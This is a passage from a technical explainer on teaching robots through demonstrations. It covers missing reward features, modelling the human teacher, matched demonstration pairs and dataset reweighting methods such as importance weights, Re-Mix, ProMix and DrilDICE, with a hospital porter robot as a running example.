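| Either | Yes | Negative without glass, positive with it | 0 | 0 |

The natural mix also fails, because it produces a robot that always drives past the glass. Without the feature, the teacher can only choose which of the two mistakes the robot makes.

Adding a second feature, which equals 1 when the robot takes the long route and there is glass on the short one, removes the error. If the porter makes the right choice nine times out of ten, the best-fitting weights are −2.2 for taking the long route and an additional 4.4 when there is glass on the short one. These weights are the same whether glass appears in 5 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations. But if the camera recognises glass only some of the time, that percentage matters again, for the same reason as with the shadow under the door.

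### What happened in experiments

Palan and colleagues had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person used both inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations, and DemPref, in which they gave one demonstration and then answered 15 questions about which of several movements they preferred. The researchers then tested the arm with the objects rearranged.

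The arm trained on five demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues found that the learned reward had overfitted the training scene, in several cases by giving too much weight to avoiding collisions. In one of the two test arrangements, the block was closer to the arm than in training, so the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. People had wanted the arm to avoid the block on its way to the goal, but demonstrations from one arrangement gave little information about how to weigh avoiding the block against reaching the goal.

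Participants thought the DemPref arm did the task better. This doesn't show how much of the failure came from the single training scene, because the systems also used different kinds of feedback and many people found the arm hard to steer. Palan and colleagues expected the first system to do better with more varied training scenes and better features. The missing denominator may also have contributed to the failure, but they didn't test that.

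Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, directly tested the effect of a missing feature. They simulated 500 people, each with different weights on three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above the table. Each person gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which movement was better. DemPref did better than Mehta and Losey's own method when it had all three features. When they removed one, DemPref got worse as it received more answers, because the robot took every answer to be about the two remaining features.

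Mehta and Losey's own method doesn't need a list of features. It trains a neural network to score the person's path higher than slightly altered versions of it, so it still compares alternatives within one scene. It beat DemPref when a feature was missing. They found similar results when simulated people physically corrected an arm's movements. A method with an incomplete list of features learned the wrong things from the corrections, and the network usually did better. But a network can learn about glass only if something in its input distinguishes a glass trolley from a linen one. If the input is a map that marks both as "trolley", the network has the same problem as the single weight.

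### When the demonstrations neglect a feature

A robot can also have the right feature but get almost no information about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at all sorts of distances. The person may not mind about the laptop, or may have been too busy to control the distance. To separate these explanations, the researchers give each feature i its own level of care, βᵢ:

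P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(ξ))

If βᵢ is close to zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. The method looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, names one that is still uncertain, and requests new demonstrations that take it into account. For these new demonstrations, it sets β high for the named feature and low for the others.

The researchers tried this with 12 people and a real arm. Each person gave three extra demonstrations per task under each of three conditions, and the researchers added them to a fixed starting set. When the robot named the neglected feature and weighted the demonstrations accordingly, the normalised reward rose by an average of 0.021. When it named the feature but treated the demonstrations alike, the reward fell by 0.017. The reward also fell when the robot only asked for more demonstrations (by 0.018) and when it first showed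 people its current behaviour (by 0.016).

These changes are small, but three of the four went in the wrong direction. People who were thinking about the named feature took less care over the others. A robot that pools all the demonstrations can wrongly infer that the other features matter less. The porter might likewise concentrate so hard on avoiding glass that the robot takes corners badly in 40 of the 50 demonstrations.

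The weighting seems to have mattered more than the robot's explanation. When Merker and colleagues applied the same kind of weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. But the explanation justified those weights, because it had asked people to attend to something specific. When people watched the robot's behaviour instead, they often misjudged which feature it had wrong.

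### Whether to assume that the person is teaching

The weighting is a simple model of the teacher. A robot could go further and assume that people choose all their demonstrations to be informative, as many of the participants did in the experiments by Ho and colleagues. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine whether that assumption is safe. In their terms, a literal person just does the task well, while a pedagogic person chooses demonstrations to teach. They also call a robot literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes is teaching it.

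A path beside some grass illustrates the difference between literal and pedagogic people. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person uses the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose a robot starts out treating "allowed" and "forbidden" as equally likely, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it concludes that there is a two-thirds chance that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it concludes that the grass is certainly forbidden, which may be wrong if the person was just walking to work.

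Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, the pairs are:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof takes three steps. A pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. A pedagogic person adapts to a literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would. A literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot. Therefore, of the two mismatched pairs, the one with the literal robot never does worse.

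They then tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people in the coloured-tile task that Ho and colleagues had designed. Each robot had to work out which of eight reward functions was the true one. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were just doing the task. The theory also predicts that the pedagogic robot will do better than the literal robot with people who are trying to teach, but the literal robot did slightly better with them, although the difference was not statistically significant.

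Part of the reason is that people differ. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70 per cent of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

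A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' behaviour much better than either model alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no better at identifying the reward. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how this can happen. One of two models gives the same nine observations four times the probability that the other does. The better predictor is more accurate about an action that only one goal could produce, but this doesn't help with inferring the goal, because the action already reveals it. On the one ambiguous action, the better predictor is less informative. As a result, it gives the true goals a probability of 12.5 per cent, compared with 14.8 per cent for the other model.

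Modelling the teacher can still help. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) describes a table with a green and a red block side by side and a blue one further off. A teacher who wants blue next to green could push the blue block over, but it would end up near the red one as well. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear. In simulations with 35 possible goals, the researchers rewarded an artificial teacher when it could infer its own goal from its demonstrations, and rewarded the learner in a similar way. The pair learned faster than a standard teacher and learner, and the advantage was greatest with few demonstrations.

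In those simulations, though, the teacher and learner were programs that used the same method of inference, so the learner was never tested with a teacher unlike the one it was designed for. With real people, the literal assumption is the better default. Departing from it makes sense when the robot has access to the instructions the teacher received, as in the experiment by Merker and colleagues. The porter can still choose informative demonstrations, since a good teacher helps a literal robot too.

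### Teaching the condition separately

Recent methods try to teach what triggers a preference separately from the preference itself. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) observe that distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is off, although the person's wish for safety is the same in both cases. Their robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it better respects a single feature. For example, the person might answer that the robot respects distance from a laptop better when it carries an empty cup nearby than when it carries a full one. The person can also answer that there is no difference. The robot uses these answers to learn how to adjust each feature to the context, and then learns how to weigh the features against each other.

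With simulated people, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, after an equal amount of earlier training. Twelve real people then taught a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on how sharp it was, and how far to stay from a stove. After only 25 questions, they rated the result as closer to their wishes than the unadjusted feature. For the distance from a person, six wanted roughly the same thing and the other six had five different preferences among them, so a hospital can't assume that all its porters would choose the same rule about glass.

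In some simulations, the robot failed to learn that distance was irrelevant when the stove was off or the cup was empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues blame the random choice of questions, which can leave out important situations. A porter who concentrates on glass also leaves out situations where the preference doesn't apply.

The teacher can also explain the demonstration. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" and marks which parts of the robot's input are relevant. Training then penalises the reward function if its output changes when an irrelevant part changes. This took up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a method that used the instruction only as an extra input. Deleting the parts marked as irrelevant worked poorly because the language model sometimes marked the wrong ones. *Causally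 Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that short written reasons also help when people compare two movements, because they make the robot less likely to rely on features that happen to accompany the preferred one. The porter could say "because of the glass", but the robot would still need an input that shows where the glass is.

A person can also give a robot the condition directly as a rule. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that turns stated preferences into settings for each context, such as keeping away from glass bottles in a supermarket. Recognising the context took about 10 seconds and updating the rules about 6. That is fast enough for a trolley left in a corridor all morning but too slow for someone stepping out of a doorway. The supermarket tests never included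 people and bottles together, so they don't show what the robot does when keeping away from one means going closer to the other.

### Demonstrating in matched pairs

With any method, the teacher can make the condition easier to learn by recording matched pairs of demonstrations, which are as alike as possible except that the trigger is present in only one. For example, the porter parks the same trolley in the same place, once with glass on it and once with linen, and both times drives from the same starting point to the same laundry.

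Without such pairs, the robot can learn to rely on something that happened to accompany the glass. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. Many sets of weights then fit the demonstrations equally well, including some that use the bowl to locate the cup and so fail when someone moves the bowl.

A robot can learn the wrong cue for choosing between two behaviours even when its demonstrations show each equally often. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports an experiment in which a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was stacked on top. The demonstrations contained as many horizontal pulls as vertical ones, but each kind appeared more often with a particular background colour. The researchers traced the failures to demonstrations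 of horizontal pulls against a white background and rebalanced the data. The retrained policy succeeded in 84 per cent of trials.

Two recent studies deliberately keep the physical situation similar while changing how an object is described. In *Pack It My Way* (2026), people taught a robot to pack objects of the same shape and mass, which the researchers described as heavy, fragile or soft. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a set of test tasks for robot arms, includes a task of putting a mug on a plate. Without changing the scene or the goal, an added sentence explains that the mug has just come out of the microwave, so the robot should hold it by the handle.

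One pair rules out only one wrong explanation, so the porter needs several kinds:

| First demonstration | Second demonstration | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Glass on the trolley: long route | Linen on the same trolley: short route | Any trolley calls for a detour |
| Glass on the short route: long route | Same glass in a side room: short route | Glass anywhere calls for a detour |
| Glass in the east wing: long route | Linen in the east wing: short route | The east wing calls for a detour |
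| Glass, and the detour takes one minute: long route | Glass, and the detour takes ten: short route, slowly | Glass calls for a detour at any cost |

The last pair changes how inconvenient the detour is instead of changing the trigger, which helps the robot learn how much the glass matters. The porter should repeat each kind of pair in different corridors and at different times of day, keeping the corridor and time the same within each pair. The recordings should also include some ordinary trips with no trolley.

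Pairs also make a missing feature easier to notice. Before training, the technician can compare the robot's inputs for the two demonstrations in a pair. If the inputs are the same but the porter took different routes, the robot needs another sensor or feature, and more demonstrations won't help. If nobody makes this check, the fitted weight can still reveal the problem. When the demonstrations are glass-and-linen pairs, a robot that can't represent glass sees the long route half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5), or zero. The porter then appears to choose routes at random, which gives the technician a reason to investigate. If 80 per cent of the demonstrations had involved glass, the same robot's weight would have been ln 4, and the porter would have seemed to prefer the long route most of the time.

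## Reweighting the examples during training

Matched pairs take time to record, and a technician may not notice a lopsided mix until the porters have taken their trolley back. The technician can still change the mix without new recordings by counting some examples more than others during training.

### Weights that restore the ward's frequencies

The standard tool is the importance weight, a factor on each training example equal to its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the training data. Suppose a technician has 100 demonstrations of equal length, 50 of encounters and 50 of ordinary passes, and encounters make up 1 per cent of passes on the ward. The weights are

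encounter: 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.02

ordinary pass: 0.99 / 0.50 = 1.98

The 50 encounters together now count as 50 × 0.02 = 1 demonstration and the 50 ordinary passes count as 99, which is the ward's mix. The same thing happens for any set of observations. If q(o) is the share of observation o in the recordings, d(o) its share in deployment and ℓ(o) the policy's loss on it, then

Σₒ q(o) × [d(o) / q(o)] × ℓ(o) = Σₒ d(o) ℓ(o)

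The q terms cancel and leave the average loss in deployment. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe two ways to apply the weights. A developer can multiply each example's loss by its weight, or sample examples in proportion to their weights.

Either way, the data become less informative. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted examples would give an average as reliable as the weighted one:

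(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 100² / (50 × 0.02² + 50 × 1.98²) ≈ 51

The technician spent an afternoon staging encounters but has roughly as much information as the 50 ordinary passes provide. Weighting encounters up is much worse. If the recordings contain one encounter and 99 ordinary passes, making the two kinds count equally requires weights of 50 and 0.505, which gives an effective sample size of about 4. Half of the loss then depends on a single recording. Recording too many encounters and weighting them down is therefore safer than recording too few and weighting them up.

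Importance weights also correct what the robot concludes from a clue. In the half-and-half recordings, the weights multiply the odds that a shadow means someone is coming by 0.02/1.98, or 1/99, as the correction after training did. This lowers the chance from 89 per cent to 7.5 per cent, the true figure for the ward.

Reweighting only partly corrects the error if the categories are too coarse. In the technician's 200 recordings, someone stepped out of 96 per cent of the half-open doors, compared with 17 per cent on the ward. Weights based only on whether there was an encounter would lower the 96 per cent to about 43. The rest of the error would remain because only 2 of the 150 ordinary recordings show a half-open door, and weighting all 150 equally does not change that proportion.

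A more basic objection is that the teacher may have stressed the encounters on purpose, and the weights remove that emphasis along with the distortion. Once the ward's frequencies are restored, a robot that takes the likelier action drives past every shadow, because 7.5 per cent is less than half. Bronstein and colleagues saw this effect at Waymo, where a correction of this kind made driving worse than with no oversampling.

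To keep the emphasis on encounters, the technician can multiply each example's weight by how bad a mistake on that example would be. If a missed encounter is as bad as 99 needless stops, the encounter weight becomes 0.02 × 99 = 1.98, the same as for an ordinary pass, so the half-and-half recordings needed no weights. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the weight becomes 20. The emphasis then depends on a number the hospital can discuss rather than on how many encounters were recorded in an afternoon.

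### Why the weights can fade

A simple model can't fit every training example, and the examples' weights influence which ones it gets wrong. A large network may fit them all, which leaves no errors for the weights to shift from one example to another. To test what weights do in that case, Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 pictures of each, and gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other.

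Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relation remained. On average, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test picture, compared with 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The effect of the weights also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing.

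The explanation lies in the loss. The negative logarithm of a probability never quite reaches zero, so a network that already classifies everything correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Suppose the most similar encounter and ordinary pass lie one unit apart on some internal scale, and the network draws its boundary at distance b from the encounter. At high confidence c, the loss from these two examples is approximately

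w₁ exp(−cb) + w₂ exp(−c(1 − b))

where w₁ is the encounter's weight and w₂ the ordinary pass's. The loss is smallest at

b = 1/2 + ln(w₁/w₂) / (2c)

With weights of 0.02 and 1.98, b is 0.27 when c is 10, so the boundary lies much closer to the encounter. When c reaches 100, b is 0.48, almost the midpoint. More training raises c, so the influence of the weights shrinks towards zero. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally analyses this effect.

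Byrd and Lipton partly restored the effect with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, which keeps c from growing without limit. But the strength of that penalty then also affects how much a rare case counts, although nobody sets it for that purpose. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weights' lack of effect to the type of loss function rather than the size of the network. They found that the weights kept their effect with losses that fall off more slowly as confidence grows. Other researchers train the network and the weights together, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024).

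The cat-and-dog result does not apply directly to robots, because many robot policies output continuous movements and developers often stop training before the network has fitted every example. At Waymo, the correction clearly changed how the car drove, so the weights still had an effect. A technician can check whether the weights matter by training the policy with and without them and comparing the two versions at the doorways. If they behave alike, changing the weights further may achieve little, and a shorter training run or a different loss is worth trying.

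### Equal weights and temperature sampling

Importance weights require the deployment shares, which the technician may not have. A common substitute is to give each of the k behaviours in the data the same total weight, 1/k. An example of behaviour i, which supplies a fraction ρᵢ of the data, then has weight 1/(kρᵢ). In the one-parameter policy of Proposition 1, the robot learns the plain average of the teacher's settings instead of the average weighted by share. For larger networks, Parekh and colleagues show that no behaviour's loss can exceed k times the total. With two behaviours and a total loss of 0.01, neither behaviour's loss can exceed 0.02, even if one makes up only 3 per cent of the data.

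Weighting behaviours equally optimizes the robot's average performance across them. This matches average performance in deployment only if the behaviours are equally common in use, and it doesn't protect the worst group if one behaviour is harder to learn. Parekh and colleagues compare dropping a ball into a large bin with throwing one at a moving target. With equal weights, the robot may master the drop and still throw badly, and further training could overfit the drop. The result also depends on how someone divides the examples into behaviours. If the technician splits ordinary passes into five kinds, the encounters' share of the weight falls from a half to a sixth.

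Temperature sampling is a compromise between the recorded mix and equal shares. It uses the formula that *Beyond the Majority* tested without success, with the power q written as 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 keeps the recorded mix, and higher temperatures make the shares more equal. In *Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets*, Patil, Belt and colleagues (2025) raised the temperature from 1 to 5 over the course of training. If 1 per cent of the recordings were encounters, this schedule would raise their share of the samples to 18 per cent halfway through and 29 per cent at the end.

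The reweighting method was applied to UniVLA, a robot model already trained on other data, using four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The table gives success rates, with the number of demonstrations per task in brackets.

| Sampling | Spatial (50) | Goal (15) | Object (15) | Long tasks (20) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded mix | 90% | 74% | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| Fixed oversampling of rare tasks | 96% | 63% | 80% | 68% | 77% |
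| Rising temperature | 96% | 86% | 84% | 73% | 85% |

Fixed oversampling gained almost nothing on average, much as in *Beyond the Majority*, so the schedule seems to matter. Patil and colleagues suggest that the policy first learns general skills from the common tasks and then adapts them to the rare ones.

Results were less favourable in a test on simulated kitchen tasks, where each common task had 3,000 demonstrations and each rare task had 50. The rising schedule succeeded in 31 per cent of trials on rare tasks and 12 per cent on common ones. The reverse schedule, which started at 5 and fell to 1, did worse on rare tasks, at 24 per cent, but better on common ones, at 17 per cent. On a real arm trained with 588 demonstrations of eight tasks, the rising schedule raised success rates, especially on rare tasks, although each task had only ten trials.

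The formula uses only the counts in the recordings. If the recordings have the ward's natural mix, τ = 1 trains for average performance in deployment, and higher temperatures move towards an average that counts every task equally. If the technician has already recorded 50 encounters and 50 ordinary passes, every temperature gives the same half-and-half mix.

### Worst-case weighting against a reference

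Counts also say nothing about how well the policy has learned each behaviour. Worst-case weighting, or distributionally robust optimisation, uses the policy's current errors instead. It trains a policy θ and a set of group weights α against each other:

min over θ, max over α: Σᵢ αᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

Lᵢ is the policy's average loss on group i, and the weights are positive or zero and add up to one. One step moves weight towards the groups with the highest loss, and the next adjusts the policy to reduce the weighted loss. The aim is to make the loss on the worst group as low as possible, however rare that group is.

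A group can have a high loss because its demonstrations are noisy, in which case extra weight won't help. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example in which the current policy has a loss of 0.90 on group A, where no policy can do better, and 0.60 on group B, where a reference policy has reached 0.50. Plain worst-case weighting puts all the weight on A. Subtracting the reference policy's loss from the current policy's leaves an excess loss of 0 for A and 0.10 for B, so the weight goes to B, where the policy can still improve.

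Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, brought this method from language models to robots. It has four steps:

1. Put the actions in each dataset on a common scale and divide them into bins.
2. Train a reference policy on the original mix, and stop before it overfits any of the datasets.
3. Train another policy while raising the weight of the datasets on which its excess loss is largest.
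4. Keep the weights, discard that policy and train the final one with the weights fixed.

The scaling is essential. Hejna and colleagues mixed ordinary robot data with data whose actions were random numbers. When they scaled the ordinary actions to lie between −1 and 1, the random data received 94 per cent of the weight, because its larger numbers produced larger losses. When both sets had the same average and spread, the random data received 16 per cent. Early stopping matters because some robot datasets contain only about 100 demonstrations, few enough for the reference policy to memorise. Its loss on them would then be near zero, and subtracting it would leave roughly plain worst-case weighting.

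Re-Mix helps decide how much weight to give each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than 60 robot datasets and over two million recorded runs. The RT-X team trained its models on 12 of the datasets, with weights based on expert intuition. The teams behind OpenVLA and a similar model, Octo, picked datasets partly by how interesting they seemed. In tests on two kinds of real robot arm, the weights from Re-Mix gave results 38 per cent better on average than uniform weights and 32 per cent better than the experts' choices.

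Re-Mix has to train two extra policies at about the size of the final one. Sima and colleagues do the search with a much smaller network, of 15 million parameters, and add a term that keeps the weights from piling up on one group. If the excess losses gᵢ stayed fixed, the weights would settle at

pᵢ ∝ exp(gᵢ / λ)

They set λ to 0.1. In the example above, this would give group B 73 per cent of the weight and group A 27 per cent. Using the excess loss alone would have given group B all the weight.

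The comparison used 9,500 recorded robot runs from Open X-Embodiment, sorted into seven groups by robot and task. Half of the recordings showed table wiping. Each method's example weights were used to train a 50-million-parameter policy five times, and the trained policies were tested on real robots.

| Weights | Average over the seven groups | Door opening | Peg insertion | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
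| In proportion to group size | 64.1% | 53.7% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Uniform | 68.4% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| Chosen by experts | 70.3% | 61.2% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Re-Mix | 74.8% | 71.8% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 78.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| ProMix without the reference | 72.4% | – | – | 54.2% |
| ProMix without the spreading term | 73.8% | – | – | 48.7% |

The 95 per cent intervals for the Re-Mix and ProMix averages overlap, and Sima and colleagues treat the two as equally good. ProMix's main advantage is its shorter search, which took 11 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 16 for Re-Mix at this size and 192 for a policy with 7 billion parameters. The 11 hours exclude the runs needed to choose λ. Without the spreading term, the average was still higher than under uniform weights, but the worst group did worse.

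All these averages count each group equally. If a robot spent half its time wiping tables, the methods could rank differently by average performance in deployment. Worst-case weighting also ignores how much harm an error would cause. If the policy quickly learns to copy the technician's stops, encounters have no excess loss and get little weight, however bad a collision would be.

### The CALVIN experiments

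Parekh and colleagues tested Re-Mix on smaller datasets in CALVIN, a simulated table-top environment with a seven-jointed arm. They used the block-picking and drawer-or-slider tasks described earlier, with the same numbers of block-picking demonstrations. For the drawer and slider, the balanced data had 15 demonstrations of each, and the unbalanced data had 10 of one and 20 of the other. They trained each policy ten times and ran it 100 times per test.

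For Re-Mix, the scarce behaviours were the middle block position and the slider. In another test, all the behaviours were equally common but a third of the demonstrations were poor. Picking had 100 good and 50 poor ones, and the drawer and slider each had 20 good and 10 poor. The table shows which changes in success rate were statistically significant.

| Comparison | Block left | Block middle | Block right | Slider | Drawer |
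|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That behaviour cut, against balanced data | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Its demonstrations then repeated, against balanced data | Same | Same | Lower | Same | Same |
| Re-Mix, against the same unbalanced data without weights | Higher | Same | Same | Higher | Lower |
| Re-Mix with a third of demonstrations poor, against no weights | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower | Same |

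Re-Mix raised the success rate on the neglected slider above that of the policy trained on balanced data. On the drawer, its success rate was lower than both the unweighted and the balanced policy's, because the extra weight on the slider left less for the drawer. In a later repeat with the same numbers of demonstrations, Re-Mix beat the unweighted policy on both behaviours, so the loss on the drawer isn't inevitable.

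The failure with poor demonstrations is more serious, because teachers who lack time to sort recordings are the ones who would want automatic weights. In a further test with 60 good and 30 poor demonstrations of picking, Re-Mix raised the poor ones' share of the weight from 33 to 53 per cent. Parekh and colleagues say that the reference policy had reliably learned the plentiful good demonstrations, so the policy in training had little left to gain from them. But their figures fit this explanation poorly, because the reference policy's loss was lower on the poor demonstrations (0.52) than on the good ones (0.93). The lower loss set a stricter target for the poor demonstrations, and the reference policy may have reached it by memorising that smaller group.

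They propose to learn a separate reference for each behaviour. To find the reference loss for behaviour i, the method takes a training step with the current weights, measures the loss on behaviour i, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made that loss smaller:

θ_new = θ − β₁ ∇θ L_α(θ)

α_new = α − β₂ ∇α Lᵢ(θ_new)

L_α is the loss under the weights α, and β₁ and β₂ set the step sizes. The weights may settle on a mixture, since examples of reaching for a block on the left can help the arm learn to reach to the middle. Once every behaviour has a reference loss, worst-case weighting runs as before. This is meant to leave each behaviour's loss equally far above the lowest loss the data allow.

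On the picking data with 30 poor demonstrations, this method gave the poor ones only 6 per cent of the weight. Success was significantly higher than with Re-Mix for the left and right positions. For the drawer and slider, the differences between methods could have been due to chance. When all the demonstrations were good but unbalanced in number, the learned reference significantly improved all five behaviours compared with the unweighted policy.

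The reason it works is less clear. The reference losses should be the lowest achievable, yet in picking they were 1.5 and 1.9, above those of Re-Mix's ordinary reference policy. If the two sets of figures are on the same scale, the search did not find the minimum. Parekh and colleagues report that learned weights fell short of weights chosen by hand. A low copying error doesn't guarantee success at the task, and none of these methods takes into account whether the robot succeeds or fails.

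### Limiting the worst case to what a robot could meet

The methods so far need someone to divide the data into groups. Without groups, worst-case weighting could put all its weight on the single moment that the policy copies worst, even if no robot would spend more than a fraction of a second there. Seo and colleagues rule this out in their method, DrilDICE, by considering only distributions that some policy could produce. If d(s, a) is the share of time spent in situation s taking action a, it must satisfy

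Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ₀(s) + γ Σ T(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

Here ρ₀(s) is the chance of starting in s, T is the chance of arriving in s after taking action a′ in situation s′, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later moments. The last sum runs over all pairs of s′ and a′. Under this equation, a robot can be in a place only if it started there or came from somewhere else. For example, the delivery robot can't spend all its time at the last doorway without travelling down the corridor.

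DrilDICE looks for the possible distribution with the largest copying error, minus a penalty for straying far from the recordings. The penalty is there because extreme weights would reduce the effective sample size. Each recorded moment gets a weight that rises with

C(s) + γν(s′) − ν(s)

where C(s) is the policy's copying error in s, s′ is now the situation that followed, and ν can be read as a running estimate of the errors still to come. A moment therefore gains weight if the policy copies it badly or if it leads to trouble later. The policy then trains on the weighted data.

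In Four Rooms, with Room 3 again over-represented, DrilDICE raised the score in the worst quarter of runs from 55.3 to 80.2. The harder test used the three simulated walking and running robots. Each cell of the table gives scores for data with 10, 50 and 90 per cent of examples near a central state. The expert's score is 100.

| Robot | Plain cloning | Worst case without limits | Worst case near the data | DrilDICE |
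|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 24.7, 35.4, 11.2 | 17.9, 24.6, 13.4 | 27.0, 36.7, 27.4 | 52.2, 67.1, 36.4 |
| Walker | 18.9, 22.9, 30.4 | 7.3, 27.8, 35.8 | 14.7, 45.1, 46.0 | 51.6, 73.7, 77.6 |
| Half-cheetah | 49.3, 38.0, 15.5 | 53.2, 32.6, 7.8 | 32.9, 26.2, 9.0 | 52.5, 55.0, 22.3 |

Nine more settings skewed the actions instead of the states, and DrilDICE had the highest average score in 17 of the 18 settings overall. Staying near the data was not enough by itself, since the method with only that limit often did worse than plain cloning. The worst-case target also mattered, because a version that kept the flow equation but looked for the smallest copying error never scored above 20 in any of the 18 settings.

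DrilDICE trains for the worst case among reachable distributions, which should include the expert's own. It needs no labels and does not need to know how common each kind of situation will be in deployment, but the recordings must show which situation followed each action, and every demonstrated action must be correct. Seo and colleagues did not test it on noisy demonstrations. A method that adds weight where the robot copies poorly could easily favour a clumsy demonstrator's mistakes, as Re-Mix did in CALVIN.

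### Weights in mixed robot datasets

Developers of large robot policies face that problem all the time, because they combine a few good demonstrations of the target task with much larger collections from other robots, other tasks or simulation. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, describe reweighting as the prevailing way to handle this. The loss is

L = α L_target + (1 − α) L_other

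and the developer chooses α. When they trained policies to clear a table with data from Open X-Embodiment and left out the weights, the policies were too unsafe to run on a real arm.

But a weight applies to the whole demonstration, which can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Wei and colleagues had 50 demonstrations of a robot sorting red and blue blocks into the correct bins and 200 that used the opposite bins. Those 200 still contained useful examples of grasping.

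| Training | Blocks placed in either bin | Placed blocks in the correct bin | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct demonstrations only | 61.9% | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| Both sets, best weight found (α = 0.9) | 87.2% | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| Opposite set used only for fine movement | 95.0% | 98.2% | 93.3% |

In a diffusion policy, the early noise-removal steps determine the general plan and the late ones refine the movement. The method in the last row therefore used the opposite set to train only the late steps.

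The middle row also shows that the formula can be a poor predictor of what a policy does. At α = 0.9, each correct demonstration had 36 times the weight of an opposite one, and a policy that reproduced the weighted frequencies would have chosen the correct bin about 90 per cent of the time. The trained policy chose it 26 per cent of the time. This may be another case of weights losing their influence in a large network, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

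Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, looked at what else determines success. In a small artificial problem, the mixing ratio explained about 20 per cent of the variation in error, while about 50 per cent depended on how closely the network's internal descriptions of the two data sources matched. They then combined 50 demonstrations from a target environment with about 3,000 from a simulator. The target data's natural share of this mix was 1.6 per cent, and the best results came when its share was between 1.6 and 30 per cent. On a real arm, the best ratio differed between tasks. A mug-tidying policy succeeded in 16 of 30 trials at 1.6 per cent and in 7 at 30 per cent, while a policy for hanging up a mug did best at 10 per cent, with 13 successes.

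### Situations with no examples

Reweighting can only change the influence of examples that are in the recordings, whatever the target. Parked beds take up 2.4 per cent of the robot's time at doorways, but the technician has no demonstrations of them. Their importance weight would be 0.024 divided by zero, which is undefined, and there is no example to apply it to. Equal weighting and temperature sampling can't give a share to an empty category, and worst-case weighting needs a loss for the category, which can't be measured without examples.

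Reweighting may or may not help when only a few examples cover a situation. Seo and colleagues also trained on recordings drawn mainly from the end of each run, with only about one example in 100,000 expected from the first tenth. The simulated walker scored 8.1 with plain cloning and 48.2 with DrilDICE, while the half-cheetah scored 2.4 and 5.7. When the recordings came mainly from the beginning of each run, the half-cheetah scored 72.7 with plain cloning. The late recordings probably had too few examples of the half-cheetah getting started for any weighting to make up the gap.

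### Choosing by what the teacher knows

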